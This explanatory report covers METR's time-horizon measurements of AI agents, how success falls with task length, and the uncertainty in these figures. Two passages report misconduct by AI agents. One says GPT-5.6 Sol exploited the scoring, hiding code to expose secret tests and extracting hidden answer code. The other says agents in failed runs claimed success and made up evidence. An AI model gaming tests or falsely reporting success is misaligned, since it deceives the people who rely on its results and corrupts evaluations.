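| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
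| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | about 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | tested Mar 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

The doubling times of 131 and 89 days also predate the correction. Even figures from the same suite can differ between publications. The paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, while METR's January 2026 list gives 94 minutes on the original suite. As with the ECI, growth rates are reliable only when all the figures come from a single edition.

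METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and the suite has none longer than about 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". The value for Mythos is only a lower bound, so it can't be used to calculate a new doubling time. Mythos appears to be ahead of Opus 4.6, but by an unknown margin. METR published further capability measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

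### What a time horizon does not mean

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time. It isn't how long an agent can run without help, or the longest task a model can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as the longest task in its introduction, although the page then explains the 50% rule correctly. o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours, even though its horizon in the paper was under two hours.

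The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its original horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone choosing work for an agent may therefore learn more from trying the agent on similar tasks than from its horizon.

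A model's eight-hour horizon describes its performance on tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and don't involve working with other people. An employee's eight-hour job may draw on months of experience with a company's systems and customers, and a program may not be able to judge the result. The most consequential misreading of the horizon is therefore to assume that the model can take over any job that takes a person eight hours.

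Many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the worked example above, the curve for a model with a four-hour horizon reaches 98% only for tasks that take people less than three minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because the suite is too small to measure such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

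A longer horizon doesn't reduce people's work in proportion. METR points out that a model with twice the horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

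## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's fitted curve shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. If a task requires all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability *p* regardless of earlier outcomes, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

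Solving *p*^*n* = *s* gives *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), the number of steps an agent can take at an overall success rate of *s*.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 80% overall | Steps at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has even odds of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, gives it the same odds on a 693-step task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Going from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% accuracy per step doubles the length of task a model can finish at even odds each time, but looks like a slowdown on a chart of step accuracy.

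The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant during a task and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but either assumption can be false for a real agent.

### The half-life hypothesis

Steps are hard to count in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon, *T*50, as its half-life:

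*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

The formula also gives every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. For a model with a four-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 77 minutes, the 99% horizon is three and a half minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is 21 seconds.

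Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents. It fit some agents better than METR's own curve did and others worse. Comparing them by eye, he judged the two curves about equal overall, although his has one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. He called for a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about one quarter, which is close enough to the one third the curve predicts, given how noisy the data are.

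People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would mean 6% success on six-hour tasks and 0.4% on 12-hour ones. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% and 6.25%, but those figures don't follow from his formula.) In METR's data, they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different abilities. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the stronger ones would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer, so the group's success rate would fall more and more slowly.

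### How the hypothesis failed

The half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, given its original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, one eleventh of the 50% horizon. The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, was no closer to the formula's prediction. Figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon.

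One likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each attempt at every task near its horizon, it would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of those tasks. METR found that it passed every attempt on about a third.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at every length, 60% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's overall success rate falls to 80% at 28 minutes, mostly because it is already failing many of the hard tasks. The rate then declines slowly, because the agent still completes most of the easy ones, and reaches 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes. Those times are almost exactly Opus 4.5's two horizons, even though the agent's failure rate is constant on each kind of task. Ord had raised this possibility in a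 footnote to his paper.

The mix of tasks can also change with length. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. Another commenter attributed the dip to the shorter group's tasks, which are mostly about cybersecurity. A constant failure rate would make success fall as tasks get longer, so subject matter must have affected the results unless the difference was chance, which is possible because METR had few tasks in either group.

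The fitted curve may account for another part of the gap. METR's type of curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The 80% horizon went from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to nearly a quarter. Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve, because when a model fails a long task whose recorded time is too short, the result is counted as a failure on an easy task.

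Hamilton (2026) tested this more directly by refitting METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task, equivalent to *S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*50)^*κ*). If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula gives Ord's curve; if *κ* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates throughout the task, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value.

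This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, because a *κ* of about 0.48 would reproduce its two horizons, but its estimated *κ* was similar to other models'. He tentatively attributed the mismatch to the small amount of data on each model.

A falling failure rate across METR's tasks doesn't prove that an agent gets more reliable as it works. The invented agent above would also seem to get more reliable, because the tasks on which it works longest without failing are mostly the easy kind. To find out whether reliability changes within a run, researchers need a task whose steps are all equally hard.

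### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

Most of the models tested, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models went longer without a mistake than small ones, although all had the same information.

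Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To see why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again.

When the history contained no mistakes, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone hurts their performance. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect. As the history included more mistakes, accuracy fell for all these models, including the largest, so earlier errors did make further errors more likely. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so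 they are more likely to produce a wrong sum after many wrong sums.

Letting the model reason before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Asking a model to check its work helped much less. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns worked well, but only because the model needs just the latest total to continue this task.

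Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once, no model without reasoning could handle more than six with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If every addition were equally likely to go wrong, these results would mean one error in about 9,800 additions for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini. Accuracy per addition would then range from 99.8% to 99.99%, so the three models would score almost the same on a test of single additions.

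Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's real work, and the experiment gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled earlier errors leading to later ones, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective in realistic tasks. Since all the leading agents now reason, the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models that showed it most clearly.

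### Where long runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. Two people reviewed each failed run, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, and marked the error that decided the outcome. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

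In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place, which it discovered at step 23 when it tried to save the result. Unchecked assumptions like this caused 31% of failures, more than any other single cause. In 58% of failures, the agent already had the information it needed but misused or ignored it, while in 33% it lacked the knowledge or skill.

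Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one mistake that the agent recovered from, so the assumption that any error is fatal is false for these agents. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. The agents acted on at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs, but did so in time in only 37% of the failed runs.

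In November 2026, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained information that contradicted the error before the run ended, but in nearly nine-tenths of those runs no agent acted on it. When agents noticed a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it came back.

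In that study, a language model did all the labelling, and no human checked its consistency. Its choice of step was, however, within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had both. Both studies also identify the decisive error in hindsight. When Zhao and colleagues tested how well another model could spot doomed runs as they happened, it caught at most 29%, and typically only once the run could no longer be saved.

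### What this means at 99% reliability

Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can't work out a safe task length from a published 50% horizon. For a model with a four-hour 50% horizon, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. METR's curve, with the slope from the earlier worked example, gives about 70 seconds, and Hamilton's with a *κ* of 0.6 gives 12 seconds. All three are a tiny fraction of four hours, but we can't tell from the data which is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

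Dividing a job into parts and checking each one can make success much more likely. If a job has ten parts and the agent gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the job 35% of the time. If a perfect check catches every bad part and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each, it completes the job 99% of the time. But more attempts don't help with tasks that an agent fails every time. The check also can't be the agent's own report, because in 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and made up evidence for it.

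Users can learn more from testing an agent on their own tasks than from its horizon, but they need many trials. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time will usually pass 20 tasks in a row, but so will one that succeeds 97% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a user would need to see it complete about 300 representative tasks in a row.

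## How certain the time-horizon figures are

METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The true figure, even for the same kinds of task, could be less than half that or several times as much. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The doubling time is more certain, because many of the errors that would change one model's horizon would also change the others.

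An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but it means models reach a given horizon earlier or later than METR's chart suggests. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, for example, models would reach each one 1.2 doublings later, which is about five months at a four-month doubling time and eight at a seven-month one. Errors that grow with task length distort the trend more, because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks.

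### The shape of the curve

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend but never turn downwards:

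log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β*·*f*(log2(*t*))

The spline *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for a model. All the models share *f* and *β*, but each has its own ability, *α*. A fuller version uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than *f* predicts from the task's length. It also allows tasks in the same family to be harder or easier as a group.

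The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for a model than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

A flat stretch also magnifies measurement errors. With a slope of 0.6, adding 0.6 to a model's log-odds of success doubles its horizon. With a slope of 0.2, the same increase multiplies the horizon by eight, whether it comes from a real improvement or a measurement error. The new fit substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR's method puts between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

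Nguyen and Fithian checked that the spline wasn't just following noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their fit beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. METR had already acknowledged that a spline would be better but kept the simpler curve, partly to make the method easy to understand. It later tried splines and found that they did no better than the simple curve, which Nguyen and Fithian think is probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each model.

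Nguyen and Fithian's work casts more doubt on the time horizons' values in minutes and hours than on the trend. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their fit doesn't use release dates, but when they rescaled their ability scores and laid them over METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks while expressing that ability only approximately in human time. They also warn that a suite with longer tasks could have another flat or steep stretch, which a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal.

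METR itself tested eleven other ways of fitting the results in March 2026. Some allowed for more careless failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular curve and averaged results over tasks of similar length. Opus 4.6's horizons were the most sensitive to the choice of method, because few tasks are long enough to determine the far end of its curve. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The alternatives mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%. Giving every model the same slope best predicted results on unseen task families, so METR's practice of fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

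The figures for older models changed less, so this error changes the trend line's slope, but only slightly. On METR's enlarged suite, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is about 5.0 months. Even if Opus 4.5's true horizon were 35% shorter than METR's figure and GPT-4's figure were exactly right, the doubling time would rise only to 5.5 months.

The dispute over 80% horizons is wider. METR's alternative fits raised them by up to 100%, while *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. A tenfold error looks unlikely, at least for Opus 4.6. METR's curve puts that model's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, and a method that follows the local success rate without assuming a particular curve gives almost the same answer. The post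 also concludes that its correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the horizons without changing the slope of the trend.

### The choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Its confidence intervals account for this. To compute them, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its results, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the horizon varies.

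A model's time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, so a model might have seen them in training. When METR left those out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem, in which case the higher score is legitimate.

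The original suite had even fewer tasks at some lengths, with only 14 that take people between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none that take two to four. METR's curve could not fit both results closely, and it put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

METR learns much less from a second attempt at the same task than from an attempt at a new one, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%.

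New tasks are expensive to make, however. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that his team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR (2026) enlarged and revised its task suite in January, its estimates of the doubling time for recent years fell by about a fifth, even though the new tasks came from the same broad fields.

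### The human times

Most of METR's human completion times come from only a few people per task. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true time. Where it has no usable attempt, it estimates the time instead, and it puts 80% of those estimates within a factor of four. The writer abstractapplic, who contributed a task to HCAST, found that METR's data listed the task's easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10.

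Because of random errors like these, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too long, so METR probably overstates horizons near the top of the suite's range. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

METR also tried to estimate what the horizons would be without such errors. It added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding about as much error as the times already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading models.

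METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which lowers its horizon estimates. In a November LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28–47%. If this increase and METR's 36% reduction both applied to Opus 4.6 and could simply be multiplied, its 12-hour horizon would become roughly 10 to 11 hours.

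ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in each human completion time through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis, but the code is public, so others can check it.

The same analysis suggests that if the contractors METR timed were systematically faster or slower than the people they are meant to represent, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

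Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives reasons to suspect such a bias. He points out that METR recruited its HCAST engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with around three successful attempts per task. He argues that nobody can generalise from so few people to all software engineers. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly.

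The pay scheme is less perverse than that suggests, because METR also paid bonuses. By Witkin's own account, anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If someone earns $75 an hour and the average time is two hours, succeeding in two hours brings in $225, or $112.50 an hour, even without the bonus for being fastest. Taking three hours brings in $300, but only $100 an hour. Working slowly therefore makes sense only for someone with nothing else to do in the extra hour.

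METR accepts that it timed newcomers to a project and probably overestimates how long an expert would take. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. If specialists were ten times as fast on every task, horizons measured against them would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

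METR can also point to similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin replied on Transformer, which published his article, that those benchmarks share many of METR's faults and that AI companies train hard for all of them. Poorly measured human times alone wouldn't necessarily make a trend too steep, but training for the tests could, because it would raise newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

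ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data. The recorded human times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. For example, if the people who did eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, a measured rise in the horizon from one minute to eight hours would be 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the doubling time would be about 10% shorter.

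Using the same human attempts differently gives a far faster trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference could come from the definition. For example, a model's log-odds of success might fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and people's by 0.4. Adding 0.6 to the model's log-odds would then double its 50% horizon but increase its human-relative horizon eightfold. The human-relative horizon also depends on how often people failed, and METR considers many of those failures poor evidence of task difficulty.

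### The top of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The lower end is less than half the central estimate, and the upper end is 5.5 times as high. At a four-month doubling time, progress from the lower end to the upper end would take more than a year. METR's David Rein, in a post that Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

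The interval is lopsided because METR needs failures to set an upper limit. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Suppose a model passes all five. If its true success rate on such tasks were 55%, it would do this only about 5% of the time, so a much lower rate is unlikely. But a model with a 99% success rate would usually pass all five too. METR therefore can't distinguish a model whose horizon is slightly above 16 hours from one whose horizon is hundreds of hours.

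This problem makes the upper limit very high when METR calculates it from random selections. Suppose all of a model's failures on long tasks are in three of the suite's roughly 80 families. About 5% of the random selections will contain none of those three. In these selections the model seems to solve every long task, so the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest one. A 95% interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of results, so these selections determine its upper end.

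Adding more long tasks narrows the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the enlarged one. But METR relies on estimated human times for most of its longest tasks. The November 2026 update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With these tasks, the suite can measure longer horizons, but if their lengths are also estimates, the newest horizons will depend even more on human times that nobody has measured.

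The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is exhausted only at 50% success and has plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours, well within the suite's range. But METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve, so a shortage of failures on long tasks makes the 80% figure less certain too. At 95%, a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

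The newest models have the widest uncertainty intervals, and they are also the ones people examine for signs that the trend has changed. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

### Runs that exploit the scoring

GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends mainly on how METR treats cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

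| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts such runs as failures. This gives a model no credit for work it didn't do, but it assumes that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly. Sol might have solved some of those tasks, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the runs as successes assumes that Sol would have solved all of them, and gives a result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

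Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated also affects the estimate, because METR has no other data from Sol on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The remaining tasks barely constrain the horizon, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. How often a model cheats may depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so another tester could get a different result even with the same rule. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says this didn't change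 its conclusions.

METR's chart stopped at Claude Mythos Preview in May, so Sol's figures never affected the trend line. Cheating could still distort later trends. If newer models cheat more often, progress will look too slow if cheating is counted as failure and too fast if it is counted as success.

### Effects on horizons and on the trend

| Source of error | Effect on a model's horizon | Effect on the doubling time |
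|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | About a fifth shorter for recent years after METR changed the suite |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models; large changes for models between 2 and 15 minutes | About 10% longer in the GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 example |
| Random errors in human times | 0–60% lower for the leading models | Under 10% in ErnestScribbler's tests |
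| Leaving out people's failures | Too short; counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47% | Under 10% in the same tests |
| Timing people who are all too fast or too slow | A factor of 2.3 either way; perhaps 10 compared with specialists | None if the error is the same at every task length |
| Giving harder tasks to stronger people | Too short for recent models | Could be shorter than METR's figure; untested |
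| Too few long tasks | Upper limit 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6 | Hides any recent change in pace |
| Treatment of cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Too long or too short, depending on the rule, if newer models cheat more |

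## Tasks longer than a day and tasks without a checkable answer

METR needs longer tasks to measure the newest models, but timing people on such tasks soon becomes unaffordable. The human attempts for the original time-horizon paper took 2,529 hours in total. Suppose METR added 20 tasks that each take a person a month, or 160 hours, and had four people try each one to allow for failures. That could take 12,800 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. The results would also come late, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 while someone finishes a three-month task.

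How hard a task is to mark doesn't depend only on its length. A program can test a compiler that took months to write, but it can't check whether somebody has judged a one-page argument well. Longer tasks do tend to be harder to mark, because a page of instructions can specify what a one-hour repair should do but not every choice in a month of work. So two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the result is finished, or even whether it is what the client asked for.

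METR's earlier tasks mostly avoided these difficulties. Witkin quotes METR's list of how those tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take and reduces "the need for sensible value judgments". Few tasks required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. Timing people on tasks that do punish mistakes is also expensive, because one slip on the last day can waste a week of paid work.

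### Measuring difficulty without a stopwatch

A comment on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* lists several cheaper ways to measure difficulty. In one, a model estimates how long each task would take a person. Testers compare its estimates with measured human times, correct any consistent error, and then use the model on tasks nobody has timed.

This saves a lot of money, but testers can check the estimates only where they have measured human times, and METR has few of those for tasks of eight hours or more. A model that accurately estimates how long two-hour tasks take may still be far off on 200-hour tasks without anyone noticing.

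The comment also suggests using observational data. A company's records, for example, may show when an engineer started and finished a project. Nobody has to be paid to attempt the task again, but the time between those dates includes meetings, waiting and other work. The people who did the project also chose it or had the right experience for it, whereas METR's contractors were new to each task. Switching to such records could therefore shorten or lengthen every horizon even if the models stayed the same.

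Many of the replacements would not produce a figure in human hours. The commenter thinks METR may be able to tell whether AI speeds up people's work tenfold but not whether a model's horizon is over 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR's November 2026 update includes both time horizons and an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model.

### The November 2026 horizons

The update by Kinniment and colleagues added a group of tasks, TH2, that are estimated to take people much longer. Some are also more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

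A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year. It falls between METR's two January estimates, 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Faisal and Newsroom America both report the original chart's doubling time as about four months, but it was about seven, so they understate the change.

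If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, and the slope is 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours and the 98% horizon about 27 minutes.

Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Todd estimated task length from Anthropic's internal capability index. This is some reassurance that the new tasks haven't produced a very different result. But converting the index into hours relies on how the two were related in earlier data, so it can't confirm that the new tasks take people a week. Todd's estimate is also near the top of the range that Cotra expected early in 2026, when she saw a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours by the end of the year.

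Errors in the estimated human times affect estimates of recent progress much more than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled about every 4 months. But if people need only 20 hours for the tasks that METR estimates at 40, the doubling time would be 9.5 months, and progress would seem to have slowed sharply.

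The same error hardly changes the trend since GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. The doubling time from then to September 2026 would be 4.5 months if Astra's horizon is 40 hours and 5.0 months if it is 20 hours. These horizons come from different editions of METR's suite, so the calculation shows how much the error matters, not the actual doubling time. Still, a twofold error is well within the uncertainty of METR's earlier estimates, and METR has little experience timing people on tasks this long.

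### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

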